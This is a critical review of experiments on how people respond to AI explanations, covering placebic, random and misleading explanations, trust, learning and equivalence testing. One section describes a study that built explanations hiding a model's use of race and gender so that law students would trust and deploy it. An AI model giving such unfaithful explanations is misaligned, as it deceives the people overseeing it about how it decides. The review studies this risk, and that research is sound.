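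Only 5.6% of participants could accurately say what the scores meant in the charts that explained a single prediction, and only 1.9% could do so for each of the other two kinds of chart. About half misunderstood the scores completely, although everyone had access to a tutorial. Participants who used the GAM read the charts more accurately than those who used SHAP.

Experience helped a little, as more experienced people tended to be less confident in the explanations (a correlation of −0.17) and in the model (−0.27). The paper calls these correlations strong, but experience accounts for only about 3% of the variation in confidence in the explanations and 7% of the variation in confidence in the model.

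This study also doesn't test superfluous detail, because the charts contained relevant information that people misused. A careful reader could have found a serious mistake using the age chart. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026), a critical review of the field, argues that explanation methods were meant for the public but have mostly helped developers find errors in their models. The survey suggests that many developers don't get much help from them either.

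### "Because it looks like a trophy"

Detail can also make people agree with an AI less. In *The Drawback of Insight*, Pias, Akter and colleagues (2024) showed about 225 American adults 60 blurred photographs each. Every photograph had a label supposedly chosen by an AI, and 48 of the labels were right and 12 wrong. Participants rated their agreement with each label on a seven-point scale.

The researchers randomly assigned participants to three groups. One group saw only the label, such as "This is a trophy." Another also saw a placebic explanation, "because it looks like a trophy". The third saw an informative explanation, which mentioned a gold cup and a white square base. Wrong labels came with equally specific reasons. For example, the same photograph might be labelled a medal because it was circular, gold and hanging from a ribbon.

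Shymanski and colleagues say the study found that placebic explanations "strongly improved agreement" compared with no explanation, but the study's own paper doesn't report this. It reports how the effect of each kind of explanation varied with people's traits, but not the overall effect of either kind.

The table shows how much agreement changed, relative to the group without explanations, for each additional unit of a trait. Standard errors are in brackets.

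| Trait | Placebic | Informative |
|---|---|---|
| Comfort with technology | +0.21 (0.08) | +0.27 (0.10) |
| Neuroticism (a tendency to anxiety and low mood) | −0.15 (0.07) | −0.13 (0.06) |
| Conscientiousness | −0.06 (0.10) | −0.15 (0.09) |

People who were less comfortable with technology, and those who were more neurotic, agreed more with the AI when it gave no explanation. Conscientiousness made no reliable difference. The effects are small on a seven-point scale, and the results for neuroticism are barely significant and would not be significant after correcting for the six comparisons in the table. The researchers measured comfort with technology using a single statement.

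The placebic texts had nearly the same effects as the informative ones, so the amount of detail wasn't what lowered agreement among these people. Pias and colleagues suggest that too much information can overwhelm some people, but it is hard to see how "because it looks like a trophy" could overwhelm anyone. The paper's subtitle, *Detailed Explanations Can Reduce Agreement with XAI*, is therefore misleading.

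The informative explanations did not lower agreement more than the placebic ones did, which is evidence against another possible cause of lower agreement, that detail gives people something to dispute. Someone who reads about a white square base can look for it in the photograph and reject the label if it isn't there, while someone who reads "It looks like a trophy" has nothing to check.

An earlier experiment, in *Don't Explain without Verifying Veracity* (2020), fits this idea better. People reviewed an AI's answers to questions about videos. They agreed with the AI most when it gave accurate explanations, less when it gave none, and least when it gave poor ones. Poor explanations made people disagree even when the AI's answer was right. Participants could compare the explanation with the video, and mistakes in the explanation apparently made them doubt the answer.

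Pias and colleagues don't separate agreement with the 48 right labels from agreement with the 12 wrong ones, so the people who agreed less may have made better judgments. They still recommend that AI systems give no explanations to users who are neurotic and uncomfortable with technology. That advice makes sense only if the purpose of an explanation is to get people to agree. A bank that followed it would send Ines a refusal letter with no reason, because a reason might lead her to question the decision.

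### How much detail people want

Recent studies mostly find that people trust an AI more when it gives them relevant detail in a form they can use. In *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review* (2026), 34 people used an AI that checked code, with three levels of explanation. They trusted it significantly more with full explanations, which linked each reason to a specific change in the code, than with none. The level of explanation accounted for about a fifth of the variation in trust, leaving aside stable differences between people. The full explanations were probably more detailed and easier to use, so the experiment can't separate the effect of detail from the effect of ease of use.

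Participants in the *Preliminary Quantitative Study on Explainability and Trust in AI Systems* preferred short explanations they could act on to long technical ones. Experts tended to value technical detail, while novices responded better to stories and examples. This counts against the idea that jargon is most persuasive to people who don't understand it, although the study didn't compare relevant and irrelevant technical detail.

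Too much detail can also make people worse at catching mistakes. Kaur and colleagues recount a study by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, which found that people who could see how a model worked were generally no more willing to follow it. But too much of this information could overload them and lead them to follow the model when it was wrong. Detail may therefore help people reject a wrong answer when they can easily check it, as with a video, but make the mistake harder to notice when there is too much to check.

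Lai and Tan's research, quoted in *XAI in Automated Fact-Checking* (2023), comes closest to testing superfluous detail. They found that "additional details including irrelevant ones" could make people follow a machine's predictions more often. This concerns irrelevant detail in general, so it doesn't show that technical language has any special effect. The fact-checking study itself found that average agreement was about the same with or without explanations, although people's ratings varied less with them. The researchers count the smaller variation as a benefit, but people can also agree with each other about something false.

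For chatbots, researchers have studied citations more than jargon. *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025) reports that people trusted a chatbot's answers more when they came with citations. Łajewska and Balog (2026), in *Trust Me on This*, asked people to compare answers from systems that look up documents before they reply. Naming the sources strongly affected trust on factual or technical questions, but people largely ignored the sources on matters of opinion. The answers people trusted were not always the better ones.

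A citation can reasonably raise trust, because readers can use it to check the answer. If nobody checks, its mere presence may still make the answer look more credible. To separate these two effects, researchers need to test citations that have nothing to do with the answer.

### The missing experiment

A direct test would use the design of the 2008 neuroscience study, with informative and circular explanations, each with and without unnecessary jargon. No study of AI explanations, including explanations of chatbot answers, appears to have done this. For a refused loan like Ines's, the four letters could each begin "We cannot offer you this loan" and continue as follows.

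| | Plain | With superfluous jargon |
|---|---|---|
| Informative | "because your debt payments take 48% of your income and our limit is 40%" | "because our gradient-boosted ensemble of 800 decision trees found that your debt payments take 48% of your income and our limit is 40%" |
| Circular | "because you did not qualify" | "because our gradient-boosted ensemble of 800 decision trees found that you did not qualify" |

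The jargon is the same in both rows and has no bearing on the refusal. If readers rate the circular letter higher with the jargon than without it, the jargon's content can't be the reason.

However, the letters with jargon are also longer, and they remind readers that a computer made the decision, which may have helped the placebic texts in the diet app. The experiment would need another pair of letters with a plain phrase of about the same length, such as "because the software that we use for all our loan applications found that". A further pair could replace the jargon with an unexplained number, such as a "model score of 0.3871", to test whether numbers and technical terms affect trust differently.

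Each participant should read only one letter, as a real applicant would. The researchers should use many different decisions, because a result from one loan decision might not apply to a medical diagnosis or a deleted comment. They should also recruit some people who know machine learning, who may be harder to impress.

After rating their satisfaction and trust, participants should answer a question that tests their understanding, such as whether the bank would accept Ines if she paid off her credit card. This matters because jargon might make the 48% and the 40% in the informative letter harder to find without changing how participants rate the letter.

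The experiment would have to be large. If jargon helps both kinds of letter as much as irrelevant neuroscience helped explanations when people saw only one version (0.18), the experiment would need about 970 people across the four versions in the table to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect. If jargon helps circular letters by that amount but doesn't help informative ones, detecting the difference would take about 3,900 people. All the AI experiments described so far had fewer than 700 participants.

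## Do people learn anything from an empty explanation, and how can a study tell?

In two experiments at the University of Tulsa, people who read placebic (empty) explanations did no better on a later test than people who read none. People who read informative explanations did modestly better than the placebic group. The researchers also claim that people found both kinds of explanation equally satisfying, but the evidence for this is much weaker.

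### Why two groups are not enough

Suppose a bank wants to know whether informative refusal letters make applicants trust it more. It sends some applicants a letter without a reason and others an informative one. Average trust is 3.0 in the first group and 3.8 in the second. The bank can't tell whether the facts in the letter made the difference or whether applicants were glad to get any reason at all.

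Eiband and colleagues, who ran the diet app experiment, proposed using placebic explanations as a baseline for such comparisons. If a third group gets a placebic letter and its average trust is 3.6, the bank can attribute 0.6 points to receiving any explanation and 0.2 to its content.

An explanation could make people pay more attention to a task, and so do better at it, without teaching them anything. For this reason, *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2021), a study of explanations for image-recognition systems, included a group that received uninformative explanations, and it criticised earlier work for leaving out such a group.

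### The perfect egg

*Explanation Format Does Not Matter; But Explanations Do*, by Chakraborty, Koelle and colleagues (2025), had no placebo control. They studied Bayesian optimisation, a method that looks for the best settings of a machine by trying some and using the results to choose what to try next. Their 213 participants adjusted a simulated egg cooker with six settings, including the egg's mass and the altitude. An AI system recommended slightly wrong settings, and participants had up to five attempts per egg to correct them and produce a perfect soft-boiled egg.

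Each participant cooked three eggs with the recommended settings alone and then three more with an explanation. The explanation was a bar chart, a list of rules or a written text. It showed which settings to change, and the written version also gave a range to try, such as an egg temperature between 32 and 34 degrees.

Participants got 29% of the eggs right without an explanation and 54% with one. Their average score on a trust questionnaire rose from 58.6 to 61.2, about a quarter of a standard deviation (the typical spread of the scores). Chakraborty and colleagues conclude that explanations improve both performance and trust.

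The explanations probably did help people cook, because they contained part of the answer. The rise in trust is harder to interpret. The eggs without explanations always came first, so participants had more practice by the time they saw an explanation. The researchers used different eggs to stop people from reusing earlier answers, but people could still get better at using the sliders and interpreting the feedback. On the trust questionnaire, participants' ratings of their familiarity with such systems rose from 2.1 to 2.4 out of 5, while their ratings of how understandable and predictable the system was stayed at 3.3. Participants had also just cooked more perfect eggs, which could by itself have made them think better of the system.

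The explanations might also have raised trust regardless of their content. To find out, the researchers could have given another group a placebic text for the second set of three eggs, such as "The AI system recommends these settings because its calculation produced them". This group would have had as much practice as the others. If its trust had risen about as much as theirs, the content of the explanations would probably not have been the cause.

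The study also doesn't establish the title's claim that format doesn't matter. The three formats didn't differ significantly in success or trust, but with 71 people per format, the study had an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it was nearly half a standard deviation or larger. That is about 15 percentage points in success rate, so one format could be noticeably better than another without the study detecting it.

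### Forks and pins

Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, used all three groups to study how people learn two chess tactics. A fork attacks two pieces at once, and a pin stops a piece from moving because the move would expose a more valuable one. They recruited participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for money.

Participants had up to ten practice puzzles and five test puzzles, each solved by two correct moves. If they made a mistake during practice, an AI agent recommended the best move. One group got no explanation. Another got a placebic explanation, which only repeated that the move was best, such as "This move is the most advantageous". The third got an informative one, such as "This forks the king and rook with your pawn". Nobody got help during the test.

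The score for a puzzle was 1/√(moves × seconds), so someone who solved it in two moves and 30 seconds would score 1/√60, or 0.129. The last column of the table shows how long a person would take to earn each group's average test score with two moves.

| Explanation | Practice score | Test score | Time for two moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.119 | 0.110 | 41 seconds |
| Placebic | 0.130 | 0.102 | 48 seconds |
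| Informative | 0.126 | 0.129 | 30 seconds |

During practice, the placebic group scored higher than the group without explanations (p = 0.024), even though the placebic texts contained nothing useful. In the test, the placebic group's average was 21% lower than in practice. The informative group scored significantly higher than the placebic group in the test (also p = 0.024), but not significantly higher than the group without explanations.

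The screen design may explain that odd result. Whenever the agent gave an explanation, everything except its latest messages blurred for a moment, which could have drawn people's attention to the recommended move. The group without explanations didn't see the blur, so any difference between it and the placebic group could come from the text, the blur or both. Comparing placebic with informative explanations is more reliable because both groups saw the blur.

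The quality of the data is a bigger concern. Shymanski and colleagues discarded 163 of the 371 attempts at test puzzles because participants hadn't finished them, had taken more than five minutes or had made more than ten mistakes. Each group lost about 44% of its attempts, so the filter probably didn't favour any group, but it may have removed people who had learned nothing. Participants' ratings of their own chess skill were also unrelated to their scores, which is strange for chess and suggests that many of them misjudged their skill or weren't trying very hard.

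The three groups did not differ significantly in satisfaction, and the researchers acknowledge that the group without explanations may have been the most satisfied. These results don't support the claim in the paper's abstract to have demonstrated that most explanations increase satisfaction regardless of their quality.

### When to claim a pension

The team's second experiment, published in December 2025, is more convincing. It used the Social Security task, in which participants choose the age at which someone should start drawing a US pension. The 189 participants, recruited through the research platform Prolific, saw each person's age, expected lifespan, marital status and basic pension, and chose an age with a slider. The correct answers came from a public online calculator that finds the choice that pays the most over a lifetime.

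Participants had 7.5 minutes to practice on ten scenarios. After each one, they saw the best age, and one group also got a placebic explanation while another got an informative one. The test had ten new scenarios, some of them about couples, with 18 ages to choose in all. Nobody got explanations during the test, and everyone could earn a bonus, which shrank by a quarter for each year of error. The table shows how far participants were from the best age on average.

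| Explanation | Error in practice | Error in test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.23 years | 2.87 years |
| Placebic | 3.36 years | 3.05 years |
| Informative | 2.95 years | 2.52 years |

All three groups improved, presumably because they saw the right answers during practice. The informative group made significantly smaller errors on the test than the placebic group (p = 0.0025) and earned larger bonuses (p = 0.0075). As in the chess experiment, people learned less from placebic explanations than from informative ones.

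The comparison between informative explanations and none is less clear. The informative group earned significantly larger bonuses (p = 0.036), but its errors were not significantly smaller (p = 0.073). Both p-values are corrected for comparing three groups. Without the correction, the p-value for errors would be about 0.03, so informative explanations probably did help. But the average participant who read them still missed the best age by two and a half years.

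The placebic group made slightly larger errors than the group without explanations. The difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.47), or reading the empty texts may have used up some of the practice time. Either way, a placebo control can't replace a group without explanations. The informative group's errors were 0.53 years smaller than the placebic group's but only 0.35 years smaller than the no-explanation group's, and the second figure matters more to someone deciding whether to add explanations to a product.

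### An equivalence test, step by step

According to their abstract, Shymanski and colleagues found that users in the Social Security experiment rated placebic and informative explanations "as equally satisfying". Other researchers have repeated this claim, including Lukassen and colleagues, who cite it without qualification. Saying that the ratings were equal is a stronger claim than saying that they didn't differ significantly.

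Researchers often treat a non-significant result as evidence of no effect. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, found the words "no effect" in 108 articles in one psychology journal, and almost all of them relied on a non-significant result. The chess paper made the same mistake when it counted a non-significant difference as evidence that people were equally satisfied. The Social Security experiment used an equivalence test, which is the right method.

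In an ordinary significance test, researchers assume that two groups don't differ and check whether the data would be surprising if that were true. In an equivalence test, they assume instead that the groups differ by at least a certain margin. If the data would be surprising under that assumption, they can conclude that any true difference is smaller than the margin. The method comes from drug research, where a manufacturer may want to show that a cheaper drug works as well as an existing one.

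The difference could go in either direction, so the usual procedure is two one-sided tests. Shymanski and colleagues set the margin at 0.5 points on a 7-point scale. One can calculate from their published statistics that the placebic group's satisfaction with the agent was about 0.05 points lower than the informative group's. The standard error, or how much such a difference typically varies by chance, was about 0.266.

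One test assumes that the placebic group's true rating is 0.5 points lower. The observed difference of −0.05 is 0.45 points, or about 1.7 standard errors, above that. If the assumption were true, a difference at least this high would occur 4.8% of the time.

The other test assumes that the placebic group's true rating is 0.5 points higher. The observed difference is 0.55 points below that, or about 2.1 standard errors, and a result at least this far below would occur about 2% of the time. Both probabilities are under the usual 5% limit, so the ratings count as equivalent. Researchers report the larger probability, here p = 0.048.

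A 90% confidence interval leads to the same conclusion because it leaves out 5% at each end. It runs from about −0.49 to 0.39, which only just fits between −0.5 and 0.5. With a margin of 0.4, the same data would have failed the test.

### Equally satisfying, or just equally enjoyable?

An ordinary test and an equivalence test can together show that two groups are different, equivalent, or both, if the difference is reliable but too small to matter. If they show neither, the study hasn't settled the question. The Social Security experiment compared placebic and informative explanations on three ratings, each the average of three statements. On two of those ratings, the tests showed neither a difference nor equivalence.

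| Rating | One of its statements | Advantage of informative explanations | Test for a difference | Test for equivalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with the agent | "I enjoyed the AI agent" | 0.04 | p = 0.84 | p = 0.048 |
| Satisfaction with the practice section | "The practice section prepared me well for the test section" | 0.23 | p = 0.45 | p = 0.25 |
| Explanatory power | "The agent's explanations helped me understand the scenarios better" | 0.30 | p = 0.09 | p = 0.42 |

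The advantages are in standard deviations. The claim of equal satisfaction rests on the first row, but only one of that rating's three statements is about satisfaction with the explanations. The other two are about enjoying the agent and enjoying working with it. People might enjoy a friendly agent equally in both groups and still notice that one group's agent explains things better.

Of the three ratings, explanatory power is the closest to what most people would mean by a satisfying explanation, and it tended to be higher for the informative texts. An advantage of 0.30 would matter if it were real, but an experiment would need about 175 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting it, and this one had 63. The result for enjoyment is also uncertain, because the researchers tested three ratings for equivalence without correcting for multiple tests, and its p-value of 0.048 would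 not stay below 0.05 after a correction.

The study also provides no evidence that an empty explanation is more satisfying than none. The group without explanations rated only the practice section, since they had no explanations to rate. The placebic group was not significantly more satisfied with that section (p = 0.61). Participants rated statements about how well practice had prepared them for the test, so the ratings may not reflect any pleasure they took in getting an explanation.

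Shymanski and colleagues rightly conclude that researchers shouldn't rely on ratings alone, but some of their ratings were related to learning. Participants who made smaller errors in the test rated the practice section higher (correlation with error −0.39) and thought the explanations had more explanatory power (−0.32). Satisfaction with the agent, the rating the claim is based on, had almost no relation to error (−0.07). However, participants answered these questions after seeing their test results, so they may have been judging their own performance.

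The errors of the placebic group and the group without explanations passed an equivalence test with a margin of half a year (p = 0.036), which the researchers take as confirmation that placebic explanations taught people nothing. But informative explanations reduced errors by only 0.35 years compared with none, which is also within the margin, so the test can't rule out that placebic explanations have an effect of a similar size. The direct comparison between placebic and informative explanations is better evidence that the placebic ones taught people less.

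### How many people it takes

An equivalence test needs a large sample if the margin is narrow. Lakens gives a formula for the number of people in each group, assuming that the true difference is zero. For an 80% chance of showing equivalence at the usual 5% level, it is:

n = 2 × (1.645 + 1.282)² × (SD ÷ margin)²

SD is the standard deviation of the ratings, and 1.645 is the number of standard errors a one-sided test requires at the 5% level. Both tests have to succeed, so an 80% chance that both do allows each a 10% chance of failing, which gives the 1.282.

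Satisfaction with the agent had a standard deviation of about 1.5. That is 3 times a margin of 0.5, so the formula gives 2 × 8.57 × 3², or about 154 people per group. Halving the margin to 0.25 would quadruple this to about 617.

With 63 people per group, the Social Security experiment had less than a 20% chance of showing equivalence on this rating, even if people were equally satisfied with both agents. The two failed tests are therefore not evidence that satisfaction differed.

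Researchers should also allow for a small true difference. If people were really 0.2 points more satisfied with informative explanations, a study would need about 310 people per group to show that the difference was below 0.5, twice as many as if there were no difference.

Bayesian statistics offers another way to do this. Lukassen and colleagues, who used language models as readers, treated an odds ratio between 0.84 and 1.20 as practically no effect on accuracy. They would accept equivalence if at least 95% of the plausible values fell within that range. When they compared full information, including a written explanation, with the bare forecast and its input data, only 34.8% of the values fell within it. They call this result "consistent with a small, non-significant effect", which is fair, but it is also consistent with a moderate one.

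### Empty but not false

A better experiment needs a placebic text that is true and contains nothing the reader doesn't already know. The Social Security text about filing at 70 meets both conditions, because the screen had already shown the answer. In the egg experiment, "because these settings are the best" would have been false, since the recommended settings needed correcting.

Some published controls don't meet these conditions. Lukassen and colleagues used an explanation written for a different week's electricity forecast. They call such texts "content-free", but the texts are full of content about another forecast. A human reader who noticed the mismatch might become less confident, which would hide any reassuring effect of an empty text.

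The uninformative explanations in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* were maps of whatever stood out visually in a picture, whether or not the system had used it. People who saw them predicted the system's decisions less accurately than people who saw no explanation. A control that misleads people makes informative explanations look more useful than they are. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), a survey of user studies, suggests random explanations as one possible baseline, but these can also mislead people.

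As with Ines's placebic letter, a text may be empty for one reader but not for another. In the chess paper, Shymanski and colleagues suggest that placebic explanations are suitable for a patient who may only want confirmation that a recommended drug treats their condition. But a patient who didn't know what the drug was for would learn something important from that explanation. Researchers could check a text in a pilot study by testing some people who have read it and some who haven't. If the readers do better, the text isn't empty.

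The placebic and informative texts should also be about equally long and appear at the same time and place. *Bridging the Dual Nature* (2026), a study in which people explained a board game to each other, reports that explanations took much longer in some conditions than in others, and that this could distort comparisons of how well people understood the game. In the Social Security experiment, one placebic text about a couple had 33 words, while the informative text for the same scenario had 19. If people like long explanations, the extra length could have raised the placebic group's ratings.

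### Choosing the outcomes and the margin

To measure learning, a study needs to test people on new cases without showing them explanations, as both Tulsa experiments did. Otherwise, people may only be copying what they have just read. It would be useful to repeat the test a week later to see whether they still remember a rule, such as one about lifespans and pensions.

If the study also measures satisfaction, participants should rate statements about the explanations before they find out how well they did. The group without explanations can rate the system's answers instead, using the same statements as the other groups. The 2022 survey recommends using more than one measure and registering the study in advance. The researchers should say beforehand which measure they will use to answer the question, so that they can't choose one afterward because it passed.

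Researchers also need to fix the margin in advance and have a reason for it. Shymanski and colleagues used 0.5 for all three ratings because the scale had seven points, but that doesn't explain why a difference of 0.4 wouldn't matter. Lakens suggests that researchers with no theoretical or practical basis for a margin could use the smallest effect they have the resources to detect. With 100 people per group, this would be about 0.41 standard deviations, or about 0.37 years on the Social Security test. That is slightly more than the whole benefit of informative explanations over none.

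A better margin for learning would be a fraction of that benefit. If the researchers counted an empty explanation as useless when its effect was less than half of 0.35 years, they would need about 450 people in each group, seven times as many as in the Social Security experiment.

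## When do people notice that an AI's explanation is wrong or meaningless?

People are most likely to notice a bad explanation when they know what a good one would look like and can quickly compare the two. If they can't check it, even a random explanation can make them follow the AI more often. A misleading explanation that matches their expectations can make them trust a system they would otherwise reject. Some people notice that an explanation is bad but follow the AI's advice anyway. Most of the experiments date from 2018 to 2023 and used simple displays, such as highlighted words or patches of a picture.

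### An empty reason has nothing to contradict

In the diet app, placebic (empty) explanations seem to have raised trust, but explanations with the wrong content have sometimes lowered it. This may be because an empty explanation contradicts nothing. Ines, the refused loan applicant, can't object to "because the algorithm assessed your application", since it is true. If the bank wrote "because your surname has seven letters", she would know something had gone wrong, because she doesn't expect banks to make decisions that way.

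A random reason doesn't always violate the reader's expectations. If the bank randomly gave the length of time Ines had lived at her address as its reason, she would probably believe it, since a bank might well care about that. If trust falls because expectations are violated, a random reason should lower it only when readers have some idea of what the reason ought to be. A true reason might also lower trust if it surprises them, while a false one they expected should not.

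A full test of the account would give some people placebic explanations and others random ones for the same task. The main experiments on wrong explanations compare them with faithful ones or with none, so they can test only the account's predictions about explanations with content.

### Cats, dogs and patches of fur

In *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019) chose a task in which anyone could spot a bad explanation. They showed 60 students 40 photographs of cats and dogs, each with a label that supposedly came from an AI. The labels were 95% accurate for half the students and 70% accurate for the rest. Some students saw only the labels. Others also saw red boxes around the parts of the picture that had supposedly decided the label. Meaningful boxes marked features such as eyes, ears and paws, while meaningless ones marked the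 background or a plain patch of fur. Each combination of accuracy and explanation had about ten students.

The students then predicted whether the AI would label each of 50 new photographs correctly. Those who had seen meaningless boxes expected significantly fewer correct labels than those who had seen meaningful boxes or none, although the AI had been right equally often for all three groups. The type of explanation accounted for about 29% of the variation in how far these predictions were from the AI's real accuracy. Students who had seen meaningless boxes also gave lower percentage estimates of the AI's accuracy than those who had seen no boxes. Meaningful boxes did not raise expectations compared with no boxes.

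Nourani and colleagues say that the students who saw meaningless boxes underestimated the AI. But a lower estimate is reasonable for new photographs, because an AI that recognizes a dog by the trees behind it may have been right by luck so far and could fail when the dog is indoors.

The experiment also made bad explanations unusually easy to notice. The researchers drew the boxes by hand, tested them on 14 people, and redrew or dropped those that people didn't clearly see as meaningful or meaningless. They also asked the students to rate how well the boxes explained each label, which reminded the students 40 times to think about the explanations. People who use a real system don't get these reminders.

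### Three classifiers of offensive tweets

In *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI*, Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert (2019) asked 327 people to play the part of a social media administrator, and had usable data from 286. Participants first sorted 15 tweets into offensive and inoffensive ones. They then sorted the same tweets again, after being told they were "very similar" ones, with a classifier's predictions on the screen. The classifier was right 97%, 76% or 3% of the time. The researchers had trained the 3% version on reversed labels.

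Some participants saw no explanation. Others saw four highlighted words in each tweet, either the ones that had most influenced the classifier or four random ones. The researchers checked the highlights by deleting all the other words and running the classifier again. The best classifier gave the same classification as it had for the full tweet 98% of the time from the influential words and 74% of the time from the random ones. Guessing would match about half of the classifications, so the random highlights must often have included an informative word, which would have made them less obviously wrong.

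The table shows the average scores on a 19-item trust questionnaire. The scores typically varied by about 0.5 between people in the same group.

| Classifier's accuracy | No explanation | Faithful highlights | Random highlights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 3.0 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| 76% | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| 3% | 2.0 | 1.9 | 2.0 |

Explanations never raised stated trust, which depended more on the classifier's accuracy. When the classifier was 76% accurate, random highlights significantly lowered trust but faithful ones did not, which fits the idea of violated expectations. When it was 3% accurate, people trusted it little whatever it highlighted, probably because its verdicts contradicted what they could read in the text.

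The results for the best classifier fit less well, because faithful highlights lowered trust as much as random ones. Papenmeier and colleagues suggest that faithful highlights seemed strange because the classifier relies on statistical patterns, while people expect it to reason as they do. They may be right, but the study didn't measure whether the highlights seemed strange. The 0.3 drop in trust is also less certain than the 0.4 drop for the 76% classifier, because each group had only about 32 people and the researchers made many comparisons.

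When people had sorted a tweet correctly and the best classifier got it wrong, 6% switched to the wrong answer if they saw no explanation, 17% if they saw random highlights and 36% if they saw faithful ones. Faithful highlights therefore made people more likely to follow a mistake, even though they lowered stated trust. However, the classifier was so accurate that each person had only about one chance to make this switch, so the 36% represents perhaps 11 people and the 6% perhaps two. The researchers call this measure of trust ambiguous and want others to validate it.

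With the 76% classifier, people followed its mistakes about equally often in all three groups (11% to 13%). But random highlights seem to have made people more independent. When a participant and the classifier were both wrong about a tweet, the participant later corrected the answer 19% of the time with random highlights, 9% with faithful ones and 5% with none. People with random highlights were also less likely to change a wrong answer to the classifier's right one. They did so 19% of the time, compared with 33% for people who saw no highlights. A strange explanation may therefore make people warier of a system in general without helping them tell which of its answers are wrong.

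### Reviews that nobody can judge

In *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, Lai and Tan (2018) asked online workers to judge whether each of 20 hotel reviews was genuine or fake. People can hardly do this, though most can recognize a dog or an offensive tweet. Without help, the workers were right 51.1% of the time, which is no better than guessing, while the AI was right about 87% of the time.

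Each condition had 80 workers. Some saw only the AI's verdict, while others also saw ten highlighted words, chosen either by their weight in the AI's calculation or at random. People followed the AI 73.4% of the time with random highlights and 78.7% of the time with highlights chosen by weight. Random highlights significantly increased how often people followed the AI compared with the verdict alone, and highlights chosen by weight increased it significantly more.

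The accuracy figures allow a rough estimate of that increase. People who saw only the verdicts were right 61.9% of the time. If they followed right and wrong verdicts equally often, at a rate r, their accuracy would be 0.87r + 0.13(1 − r), which gives an r of about 66%. They followed right verdicts slightly more often than wrong ones, so the true rate must be a little lower. Random highlights therefore raised the rate by at least 7 percentage points, more than half the increase with real highlights.

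In this task, random highlights worked much like a placebic explanation. This fits the idea of violated expectations, because people who can't tell a fake review from a genuine one don't know which words should matter. The highlights also didn't show whether a word counted for or against a review, so readers had little to disagree with.

Following the AI more often was a good strategy here, since it was right far more often than the workers. But a similar calculation shows that people who saw real highlights followed about 74% of its wrong verdicts, compared with 79% of its right ones. The highlights persuaded people but did little to help them recognize mistakes.

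People also failed to recognize that a stated accuracy was poor. Some workers read that the AI was about 50% accurate, which is no better than a coin toss, yet they followed it more than people who read nothing about its accuracy. When the text added that the AI was "correct 5 out of 10 times", workers followed it about 10 percentage points less, and no longer differed significantly from people who had seen only the verdict.

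Misleading explanations also raised trust when Sadeghi and colleagues gave people a task that was hard to check. But poor explanations lowered agreement in *Don't Explain without Verifying Veracity*, where people could check them against a video.

### A reason made to order

Even people who know a subject well may accept a false reason if it is the one they hoped for. To create such a reason, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020), in *How do I fool you?*, surveyed 47 law students, whom they call domain experts, about computer models that predict whether a defendant released on bail will flee or commit another crime. The students most wanted such a model to ignore race and gender, and to consider whether the defendant had been in jail before or had failed to appear in court.

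The researchers then built a model that did the reverse, using race and gender and ignoring the two facts that the students considered most relevant. They produced three explanations of it, each a list of if-then rules. In the main experiment, 41 of the students saw either the model's real rules or one of the explanations, and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

| What the students saw | Race and gender | Past jail and missed court dates | Share of the model's predictions it reproduced | Students who trusted the model |
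|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's real rules | Included | Left out | 100% | 9.1% |
| Explanation 1 | Left out | Left out | 97.3% | 70% |
| Explanation 2 | Included | Included | 98.9% | 10% |
| Explanation 3 | Left out | Included | 98.2% | 88% |

The explanations could leave out race and gender and still reproduce nearly all of the predictions, because other facts about a defendant are related to both. Suppose a bank refuses everyone from one district, and everyone there rents their home while everyone elsewhere owns theirs. The rule "refuse anyone who rents" would predict every refusal, even though the bank decides by district. An explanation can therefore match every prediction without being faithful to how the system works.

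Each group had only about ten students, but chance would very rarely produce a gap as wide as 9.1% to 88%. The students' comments also showed that they decided mainly by whether race and gender appeared. The gap between 70% and 88% could easily be due to chance, so the study doesn't establish that adding the facts the students wanted made a further difference.

The students easily noticed reasons they objected to unless the explanation hid them. In this experiment, the true explanation of the model violated their expectations, while the misleading one met them. A violated expectation can therefore alert people to an unacceptable reason, but it doesn't tell them whether the explanation is true.

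Lakkaraju and Bastani had warned the students that the explanations showed correlations rather than causes, but many still trusted the model. The researchers also let the six remaining students explore different explanations, for instance by asking how the model treated defendants of different races, and only one of them trusted it. Six people are too few to prove much, but it makes sense that asking about race would help people more than a general warning.

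### Noticing a bad explanation and following the advice anyway

Noticing that an explanation is wrong is also not enough to change what people do. In *Are Visual Explanations Useful?* (Chu, Roy and Andreas, 2020), 1,058 online workers guessed people's ages from photographs of their faces, in most conditions with the help of an AI's guess. Each condition had about 83 workers, who each made about ten guesses. Some also saw coloured patches that supposedly marked what had influenced the AI. Faithful patches mostly covered the eyes and lines on the face. Patches from an AI trained on altered pictures often covered the background as well. Random patches lay around the edges of the picture, away from the face.

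None of the patches significantly changed how close people's guesses were to the AI's guess or to the person's real age. On average, people rated the faithful explanations 5.37 out of 7, the second set 5.05 and the random ones 4.71. These ratings are surprisingly high, perhaps because the question asked both how easy the explanations were to understand and whether they seemed reasonable. Someone could understand that the AI had looked at a wall without finding this reasonable.

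Some participants noticed the problem. One wrote that the AI had done a poor job of recognizing faces, but went along with it because "the ages sound mostly correct". This is sensible enough, since people have a rough idea of how old somebody looks and can judge the answer without the explanation. The results don't rule out an effect from random patches. The 95% confidence interval includes the possibility that people's guesses were almost 1.5 years further from the AI's, about 40% more than the usual distance.

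In a study using Eurovision Song Contest entries, people hardly seem to have noticed that an AI's explanations were meaningless. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2023), in *My, my, how can I resist you?*, gave 80 people the lyrics and a 20-second clip of ten past entries and asked whether each had come first or last. Participants then saw the predictions of an AI called "ABBA-cadabra" and could change their answers. The researchers had invented the AI and chosen half of its predictions to be wrong. Forty participants also saw "bogus explanations", which the researchers produced by picking a random line from each song and having ChatGPT explain why that line had influenced the prediction.

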